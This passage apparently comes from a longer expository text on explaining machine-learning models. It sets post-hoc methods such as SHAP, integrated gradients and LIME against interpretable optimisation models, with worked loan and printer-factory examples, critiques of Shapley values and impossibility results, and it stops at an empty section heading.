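# Explaining opaque learned models after the fact versus using interpretable optimisation models

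## Learned models, optimisation models and what it means to explain them

Computers recommend decisions in two different ways. In machine learning, a program finds a pattern in past examples and applies it to a new case, for example to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay. In operations research, which applies mathematics to planning, an analyst writes down a goal and a set of limits, and software searches for the plan that best meets the goal within those limits. In *Explainable Optimization*, Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) write that the people who act on optimisation models include clinicians who approve surgical schedules and planners who allocate disaster relief.

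People who receive a recommendation from a learned model or an optimisation model may want reasons before acting on it. The literature on explaining learned models is very large, while the literature on explaining optimisation models is small and mostly recent, perhaps because a written objective and constraints already look like an explanation.

### Fitting a function to examples

A learned model is a function. Numbers describing a case go in, and an estimate comes out. Each input is a feature: for a loan, the applicant's income, debts and missed payments. Nobody writes the function by hand. An analyst picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers in them, collects past cases whose outcome is on record, and runs a training procedure that looks for

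$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is all its adjustable numbers, $x_i$ holds the features of past borrower $i$, $y_i$ records whether that borrower repaid, and $\ell$ measures the error in the model's output. Training changes $\theta$ until the total error is small.

Whether a person can read the result depends on the family. If $f_\theta$ is a weighted sum of five features, it has five weights, each with a plain meaning. A neural network chains many such sums together in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a large network has millions or billions of weights, and the effect of one feature on the output depends on the values of all the others, so hardly any weight means anything by itself. The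 owner can therefore inspect every weight and still not know why one applicant scored badly.

A model can be opaque because it is complex or because it is secret, as Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The term "opaque model" covers both cases. COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US parole and bail decisions, is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect its formula, however simple it may be. Disclosing the formula would solve that problem, but disclosure would do little to make a neural network easier to understand.

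### Writing down a goal and its limits

An optimisation model has three written parts: the choices open (variables), the quantity to make as large or small as possible (the objective), and the limits that any plan must respect (constraints). Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, a study based on interviews with 15 people who build such models, include a toy example small enough to solve by hand. A factory makes colour printers at a profit of 200 dollars each and black-and-white printers at 70 dollars each. One team can build at most 20 colour printers a day, another at most 30 black-and-white ones, and every printer has to pass through a tray-installing machine that handles 35 a day. With $p_c$ and $p_{bw}$ for the two daily quantities, both whole numbers, the model is

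$$\max\; 200\,p_c + 70\,p_{bw} \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_c + p_{bw} \le 35,\quad 0 \le p_c \le 20,\quad 0 \le p_{bw} \le 30.$$

Each slot on the tray machine earns 200 dollars if it is used for a colour printer and 70 if it is used for a black-and-white one. So the best plan is to make all 20 colour printers and use the remaining 15 slots for black-and-white ones, for a profit of 5,050 dollars.

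Real models can have millions of variables and constraints, which is too many to solve by hand. People instead use a solver, software that finds the best plan for any model in the right format. A common method, branch and bound, splits the possible plans into groups and discards a group once it has proved that no plan in it can beat the best one found so far. When a problem is too large for this method, practitioners use a heuristic, a quick procedure that finds a good plan that may not be the best.

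Every number in the printer model stands for something that a person chose or measured. The 35, for example, is the capacity of a machine, so anyone who doubts it can check the machine. No weight in a neural network can be checked in this way.

### What people want to know

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, adopts the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. People who receive recommendations also ask other questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a bank of questions that existing methods for learned models could answer, then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about which ones users raised. Their nine categories include the training data, "why", "why not" and how well the system performs. The evidence about users is second-hand, since it comes from designers,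 and all of them worked at one company. For a decision-maker, the list reduces to about five questions, which apply to plans as well as forecasts.

| Question | Of a forecast that a shipment will be late | Of the printer plan |
|---|---|---|
| What drove this result? | Which features pushed the estimate up: the weather, the carrier, the port? | Which limits hold profit at 5,050 dollars? |
| Why this and not that? | Why "late" when the last shipment on this route was on time? | Why 20 colour printers and not 10? |
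| What would change it? | Would another carrier turn "late" into "on time"? | How profitable must a black-and-white printer be before the plan shifts? |
| Is it right? | How often do forecasts like this one come true? | Are the profits and capacities accurate, and is a limit missing? |
| What will the system do next time? | Will a similar shipment next month get the same forecast? | What will the factory make if the tray machine slows down? |

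The answers matter because they affect what people do next. Liao and colleagues interviewed a designer working on a supply-chain tool, who said its users needed to know why the tool predicted a delay. They could do nothing about a storm, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

Explaining why a model produced an output often doesn't show what would change it. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) separates a "why" explanation, which reports the features or logic behind an output, from a "how-to" explanation, which gives a change that would have led to a different output. A refused applicant who learns that her debts counted against her still doesn't know how much she would have to pay off. The same distinction applies to optimisation. In the printer factory, colour printers come first because they earn more per slot, but it took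 a separate calculation to find that the plan changes only once a black-and-white printer earns more than 200 dollars. In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) imagine a resident who asks why a health-care planner opened no facility in her district. Their sample answer is that the district would have got one if the population had been 10% higher.

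### Justifying a result and deriving it

There are two broad ways to make a model's output understandable. In post-hoc explanation, a separate procedure computes an account of the output after the model has already been built. In inherent interpretability, the builder restricts the model from the start to a form that people can follow. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the decision logic of such models as explicit by design and limited to "human-scale complexity". Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this kind and that people should stop explaining black boxes.

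Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, distinguish explainable from interpretable systems in a way that applies to both forecasts and plans. A system is explainable if someone who has both the case and the result can get an understandable justification of the result based on the case. It is interpretable if an understandable rule lets a person deduce the result from the case alone.

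An interpretable system lets people predict its next result without running it, which a justification of a single result usually doesn't. Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "The model refused you mainly because of your two missed payments." That may be a good justification, but a colleague who reads it can't work out what the model will do with the next applicant, who has one missed payment and a lower income. If the bank's rule is instead to refuse anyone with more than one missed payment in the past year, the colleague can apply it to the next applicant without seeing the system's answer.

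Goerigk and Hartisch admit that the weak point in both definitions is the phrase "easily comprehensible". They note that one could call linear programming interpretable, since the simplex algorithm, a standard step-by-step solution method, provides a rule for getting from the case to the result. A mathematician might accept that, but a shift worker who wants to know whether she'll be working on Saturday would not. Calling a system interpretable therefore means little unless one knows who is supposed to understand it.

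### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be easy to follow but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

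In the printer factory example, a manager who is told that the plan has only 15 black-and-white printers "because demand for them is weak" would probably accept this explanation. But the model doesn't include demand. The plan has only 15 because colour printers fill the other 20 slots on the tray machine, so spending money on advertising black-and-white printers would not change it.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model, so measuring its effect on decisions does not measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though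 the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Researchers can check faithfulness only indirectly, because people can't follow the model well enough to know what a correct explanation would be. They use proxies, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier concluded that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable for any approximation, and that researchers should instead ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

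In practice, people do not always check faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 24% said that they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% said that one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Yet about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond. Still, these results are what one would expect if plausibility is easier to notice than faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that faithfulness is not enough, since a correct explanation can be too coarse to be useful.

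Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

### Three things that pass for transparent optimisation

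People who recommend optimisation as the transparent alternative to an opaque model may mean any of three things, with rather different merits.

The term "interpretable optimisation model" most often refers to an ordinary optimisation model, whose goal and constraints anyone with some training can read. An analyst in transportation told Lawless and colleagues that "99% of the time" the customer finds something missing from the model, and a missing constraint is the sort of error a person can find by going down a list. But Lumbreras and Ciller (2025), in *Interpretable Optimization*, observe that while people can understand the elements of the model, because a human designed them, they can't understand the link between those elements and the solution. They describe planners of electricity networks who know every equation in the model and still can't tell which of the new lines in the plan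 relieve congestion and which connect renewable generation.

A written model can feel like a black box to the people around it, as the interviews show. One modeller said optimisation can come across as a "magical box", and another said that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, was "still like a black box" after some time spent experimenting with its settings. (The second complaint is more about the solver's inner workings than the plans it returns, but it came from someone who builds these models.) Goerigk and Hartisch add that a solver may return a completely different plan when circumstances change, and a planner then has to explain why the factory is doing something different from the day before. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) notes that the traditional explanations, such as sensitivity analysis (working out how the answer responds to changes in the numbers),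 often require a mathematical background. The word "optimal" may also mislead. Goerigk and colleagues say it can give "a false sense of explainability", because different analysts can model the same real problem with different constraints, objectives or estimates and get different optimal plans.

A stricter kind of transparency requires the optimisation model to produce both its plans and a simple rule for choosing among them. Goerigk and Hartisch propose this for problems that recur with changing numbers. The output is a handful of plans and a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that selects a plan based on the day's circumstances. Such a system is interpretable in their sense, though requiring a simple rule may make the plans worse. They explicitly do not claim that the procedure for finding the rule is interpretable.

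The remaining meaning belongs to machine learning. Training a model is a search for the best $\theta$, so an analyst can limit that search to very small models and look for the most accurate one. Rudin's example is a model for predicting rearrest, produced by a program called CORELS. It has three if-then rules, uses only age and the number of past crimes, and by her account is as accurate as COMPAS. A person can apply it in seconds. But the optimisation took place during training, and its objective was to fit the data with few rules. The finished model outputs a prediction and does not include what a court should aim for or how many places a supervision programme has.

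### Predicting and choosing

The two approaches differ mainly in what they produce. As Lawless and colleagues put it, machine learning produces predictions and optimisation produces decisions. A hospital may have an excellent estimate of each patient's risk and still not know how to fill 25 beds. It could admit the patients at highest risk or those whom a bed would help most, and these may be different people. The hospital has to state a goal to choose between these policies, and it has to account for the number of beds to carry out its choice.

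Being right also means something different for the two kinds of model. The bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, so over many loans it can measure how good its predictions are. The factory can't check its plan this way, because it never sees the profit it would have made with the plan it rejected. A solver can prove that no better plan exists for the model as written, which is a stronger guarantee than any predictor can offer, but the proof doesn't show whether the model matches the factory.

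Many decisions, then, suit only one of the two approaches. An optimisation model can schedule the printers without any past examples, but a doctor can't work out what is in a scan from a list of constraints. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that large language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable form, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for them.

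The two approaches compete mainly where a decision about a single case follows almost directly from a prediction, such as whether to grant a loan or detain someone. An institution can make these decisions using either an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation or a small tree or score fitted by optimisation. The approaches can also compete in planning, when a developer trains a network to output plans directly instead of using a solver. Elsewhere, learned models and optimisation models often work in sequence. For example, a learned model forecasts next week's demand, and an optimisation model plans production around the forecast. A manager who asks why the factory is making so few printers may then need an explanation of the forecast, the plan, or both.

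## Feature attribution: how the numbers are computed and what they mean

Suppose a bank's opaque model gives an applicant a score of 90, while the average applicant gets 40. A feature attribution splits the 50-point difference among the applicant's features, for example 30 points for income and 20 for the payment record. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about 71% of respondents had used such a method, and together they named 16 techniques. Just over half of all respondents said they chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

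The choice matters because two techniques can split the same 50 points differently with no arithmetic mistake in either. Two of the best-known techniques are SHAP, which works for any model, and integrated gradients, which was designed for neural networks.

### Adding features in every order

SHAP's calculation comes from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. To apply it to the bank, suppose for now that we know what the model would output with each combination of the applicant's two features: 40 with neither, 60 with income alone, 50 with the payment record alone, and 90 with both.

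If income comes first, it adds 20 points and the payment record then adds 30. If the payment record comes first, it adds 10 and income then adds 40. There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's method averages each feature's contribution over both. Income gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and the payment record gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20, which add up to the 50-point difference.

With $n$ features there are $n!$ possible orders. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ for the set of all features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

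$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

This is the only way of dividing the total that meets all three conditions listed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020). Two features that always add the same amount must get equal shares. A feature that never adds anything must get zero. If $v$ is the sum of two games, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in those games.

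### How SHAP removes a feature

The bank example assumed we know what the model would output with income alone. But most learned models need a value for every input, so "income alone" has no obvious meaning. One older approach trained a separate model for every subset of features, which for 20 features means about a million models.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which keeps the one trained model $f$ and averages over the missing features:

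$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $x$ is the applicant and $X$ is a random member of the population. To find the output for income alone, one averages the model's output over everyone with this applicant's income. With no features known, $v$ is the average output over the whole population. Putting this $v$ into Shapley's formula gives the SHAP values, which satisfy

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n.$$

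SHAP, like several earlier methods including LIME (which fits a simple model around a single case), explains an output as a sum of one term per feature. To justify SHAP, Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values both add up to the output and are consistent. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall. The theorem takes $v$ as given, so it determines how to divide the total only once someone has decided what removing a feature means. Much of the later argument about SHAP is over that decision.

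Computing exact Shapley values requires $v(S)$ for every subset, so SHAP generally estimates them from a sample of subsets. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's estimates with exact values on types of classifier that have exact algorithms. The estimates essentially never matched the exact values, and they almost never ranked the features in the same order.

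### Why an important feature can score zero

For a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to a formula that one can work out by hand. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, its attribution is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

In a model whose score equals the applicant's income, suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the average is 5, and this applicant earns 5. The attribution for income is the applicant's income minus the average, or 5 − 5 = 0. Yet income is the only input the model uses, and one more unit of it would raise the score by one.

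The zero is correct because the applicant's score equals the average, so there is no difference to attribute. An applicant who earns 8 gets an attribution of +3 and one who earns 2 gets −3, though an extra unit of income would change all three scores by the same amount. The sign of the attribution shows whether the feature contributes more or less than average to the applicant's score, not whether raising the feature raises the score.

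Readers can easily mistake a feature's attribution in one case for its general effect. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks, says a negative attribution means that the feature "generally decreases the output". For the applicant who earns 2, this would mean that income generally lowers the score, which is false.

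### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A more direct way to measure how much a feature matters to a neural network is to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why the gradient fails as an attribution, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, even though the output rose to 1 only because $x$ moved from 0 to 2.

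Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole route from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case being explained. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature $i$. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. The change in $x$ is 2, so $x$ gets an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output.

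The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. SHAP has the same property, with the population average in place of $f(x')$. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, which applies integrated gradients to a simple kind of optimisation model, argues that completeness gives each number a tangible meaning, because a user can read it as part of a known total without comparing it with other cases. This is an advantage over scores that only rank features.

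But the total depends on the baseline. In the income model, the applicant who earns 5 gets an attribution of 5 against a baseline of 0, zero against a baseline of 5, and −5 against a baseline of 10. All three are correct, because each measures the difference from a different baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using an input for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an image model. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network recognises an object by its dark parts. SHAP's baseline is easier to overlook because it is a population. If a bank uses the customers of a wealthy branch, who earn 8 on average, the same applicant's attribution drops from 0 to −3.

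Two complete methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two features, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the actual input. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first feature is always the smaller one along that line, so the method attributes the whole output to that feature. Shapley's method changes one feature at a time and averages over the two possible orders. Whichever feature changes first has no effect, since the other is still 0, and the second raises the output by 1, so each gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

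The original argument for integrated gradients was that only this method satisfies certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Shapley values also have a uniqueness theorem. A user choosing between the methods therefore has to choose between sets of axioms, and most loan officers, for example, have no view on which set is better.

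### A feature and its exact copy

Lundberg and Lee's definition, known as the conditional rule, averages over people who share the applicant's known features. The interventional rule keeps the known features fixed and draws the rest from the whole population, ignoring any link between the known features and the rest. The two rules agree when features are independent but can differ sharply otherwise.

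Suppose a model uses only feature A, with $f = A$, and feature B is an exact copy of A. Both features have a mean of 0 and equal 1 in the case being explained.

| Features known | Output under the conditional rule | Output under the interventional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the row for B. Under the conditional rule, knowing that B is 1 implies that A is 1, so the expected output is 1. Under the interventional rule, A still varies freely and averages 0, so the expected output is 0. Shapley's formula therefore assigns one half each to A and B under the conditional rule, but 1 to A and 0 to B under the interventional rule.

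Kumar and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement over whether a feature like B should get credit. Some researchers think it should. For example, an auditor may suspect that a lender uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, and the conditional rule can give race a share of the credit even if race doesn't directly affect the model's output. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it alone could never change the output, so they prefer the interventional rule, which always gives such a feature zero.

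Both rules have drawbacks. The interventional rule runs the model on combinations that don't occur in reality, such as A at 1 and B at −1. This is harmless when $f = A$, but neural networks aren't trained to give sensible outputs for such combinations. In an attack cited by Kumar and colleagues, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial combinations that SHAP's software generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

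The conditional rule needs an estimate of how every group of features relates to every other, and its answers depend on which columns are in the data. Suppose the model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each with a mean of 0 and a value of 1 in this case. Each gets one half of the output. If we add a column C that duplicates B and count it as a third feature, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive gives A two thirds and B and C one sixth each. A's share rises even though the model computes the same thing as before.

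One proposed fix counts only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so a copy gets no credit once the original is known. This requires knowing which features cause which, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

Users may not know which rule their software applies. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional rule, but Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, assumes that features are independent, so in effect it uses the interventional rule. In the copied-feature example, it therefore gives A all the credit, although the definition splits the credit equally between the two features.

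### The impossibility theorems

The income example showed that an attribution can be zero even when the slope is steep. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a person who uses attributions to infer how a model behaves may do no better than by guessing at random. The result applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The model must also come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

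The income example shows how this can happen if we compare the model $f(x) = x$ with the model $g(x) = 10 - x$, again with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 10 and an applicant who earns 5. Both models give this applicant a score of 5, which is also their average score, so SHAP attributes zero to income in both. But one more unit of income would raise the applicant's score under $f$ and lower it under $g$.

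Anyone who sees only the attribution has to answer "would more income help?" the same way for both models. If they answer yes with probability $p$, they are right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person answered by tossing a coin.

The same construction works when the attribution isn't zero. An attribution of +3 shows that the applicant's score is 3 above the average, but an adversary could still give the curve any slope in a narrow window around the applicant's income, then bend it elsewhere to offset the effect on the average. This requires a class of models rich enough to contain all of these curves, so it fails for a class with only straight lines. The construction is easier for integrated gradients, because with a single feature the attribution depends only on the values of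 $f$ at the two ends of the route. With several independent features, the adversary can add up one such curve per feature, and both methods then compute each feature's attribution from its own curve alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to two tasks that people often use attributions for. One is recourse, which means finding out which change would improve a person's outcome. The other is detecting spurious features, which means checking whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as the background of a photograph.

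The theorems show that attributions can fail in the worst case, but a particular trained network may well be smooth enough for its attributions to track its slopes. A user who has only the attribution can't tell whether this is such a network. To find out, they would have to examine the model's behaviour directly, and they could then answer their question about the model without the attribution.

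Feature attributions are still useful in some cases. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from its mean gives its weight, unless that distance is zero. For a very small change to a feature, the plain gradient correctly predicts the change in output, although it doesn't divide credit properly among the features. For a change of any size, the user can run the model again with the new value, for example by entering 6 to learn what happens if the applicant earns 6. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends such repeated queries once the user has said exactly what they want to know. Each change takes one extra run, but the number of runs grows quickly if several features may change together.

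*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result showing that attributions that assign one number per feature fail even for extremely simple functions when there is a single group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features can't. For example, a bank could report one number for "credit history" instead of dividing it among five overlapping measures of late payment.

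### Objections to the Shapley value, and replies

Kumar and colleagues also question whether Shapley's conditions suit the problem. The third condition, that when two games are added together, so are their shares, is natural if the model itself is a sum, but it has odd results for other models. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with a mean of 0. The features then get equal shares whatever their values. If the first is 10 and the second is 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets one half, even though raising the first by one unit adds 0.1 to the output and raising the second by one unit adds 10.

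They also object to comparing each result with the average. If a model outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", the average may be 0.6, a result that no applicant ever gets. A refused applicant would rather know why her result differs from a successful applicant's. Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, address this by letting the analyst choose the comparison group, such as approved applicants only. This is an improvement because it makes the baseline explicit, but each share is still an average over many partial changes and need not match the effect of any one of them.

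Huang and Marques-Silva have a more basic complaint: that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and otherwise it is irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a model of two features:

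| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the example being explained, both features are 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1, so the second is irrelevant. But the first feature gets a SHAP value of 0 and the second gets 0.25.

With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, a loss of 0.25, so its average contribution is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 if learned first and nothing if learned last, for an average of 0.25.

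So the zero is an accurate average of two opposite effects. It misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the feature doesn't matter, but that reading is common. Huang and Marques-Silva say that a value of zero is usually interpreted as no contribution. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. How often this happens in practice is less clear, because the examples treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, while some combinations are more common than others among real applicants.

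One defence of SHAP is that it measures how much each feature moves the expected output, not relevance in this sense. A lender who wants to account for a score in points may find that more useful than a list of features that guarantee the score. The critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) offer another defence in *The Explanation Game*, arguing that the fault lies with the choice of $v$ and that Shapley's formula is worth keeping. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) takes the same approach, replacing the expected output so that the result measures voting power.

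The simplest version sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the model above, the first feature alone guarantees the output and the second alone doesn't, so Shapley's formula gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second, as the critics want. Létoffé and colleagues survey this work under the name "corrected SHAP scores", including methods for computing the scores efficiently. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value for the same purpose.

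In the simple version of the correction, the numbers add up to 1 for every case, so they no longer account for the difference between an applicant's score and the average. They also don't help with the question behind the impossibility theorems, because in the one-feature income model, income would get a value of 1 whether the model was $x$ or $10 - x$.

### Sentences that an attribution supports

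For the applicant who earns 8, an accurate sentence would be "Income accounts for the 3 points by which this score exceeds the average over all applicants." This includes the baseline, and if the features were correlated, it would also have to include the rule for removing them. An analyst can compare the shares of several features in the same way if they all come from the same calculation.

Attributions can also show that a model uses a feature it shouldn't. Under the interventional rule, a feature that can't affect the output gets a share of exactly zero. So if a bank computes the shares exactly and the customer's account number gets 0.4, the model's output depends on account numbers, and a developer should find out why. However, a feature with a share of zero may still affect the output, as the income example shows.

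An attribution describes the model, not the world, so a high attribution for income doesn't show that income causes people to repay. Suppose a hospital weighs patients in their clothes and records the weight of the clothes separately. A model that estimates body weight will subtract the weight of the clothes from the total, so that weight gets a non-zero attribution even though it may be unrelated to body weight. Statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to them. Agreement between methods is poor evidence of cause even inside a model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that SHAP and integrated gradients agreed with each other far better than with the measured effects of altering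 a small language model's internal features.

A positive attribution for income also doesn't mean that a person should raise their income further. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, and a person at $x = 1$ gets 2, so the attribution is +2. But 2 is the highest score the model can give, so changing $x$ in either direction would lower it.

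The bank also cannot tell an applicant, "Your debts lowered your score by 12 points, so paying them off would raise it by 12." The 12 points are an average over many combinations of known and unknown features, measured against other people's debts. To find out how paying off the debts would change the score, the bank has to enter the new debt figure and rerun the model.

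## Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations of learned models

A bank can rerun its model on thousands of copies of an application, altering details such as the debt figure, then fit a simple formula to the results and show it to the applicant. This formula is called a surrogate model because it imitates a more complicated one. The bank can also search the altered copies that get a different result for the one closest to the real application, and report only what changed, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they work even when nobody can understand the model's internal workings.

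### How LIME explains one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single case. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain its output for one post, LIME goes through five steps:

1. Describe the post in terms a person can follow, here by listing the words in it. The model itself may use much less readable inputs.
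2. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original post.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few words to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

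Here $f$ is the opaque model, $x$ is the original post, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ records which words are left in it. $g$ is a candidate from $G$, the family of simple models allowed. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.02. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises complexity. For text, it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise.

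Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the chosen words by least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain an output of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop, but they needed about ten minutes per picture for an image network.

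If deleting the word "Posting" lowers the model's probability of "atheism" by about 0.3 whichever other words remain, "Posting" gets a weight of about 0.3. The real classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which has anything to do with religion. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, so the problem was not visible from its accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting" in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

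Ribeiro and colleagues also name two situations in which LIME can't give a good explanation. First, the readable description may leave out what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of image patches can't show that it is responding to the colour of the whole picture. Second, the model may be so nonlinear near the case that no weighted sum fits it well. LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, and they suggest showing users this measurement.

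### The neighbourhood decides whether income matters

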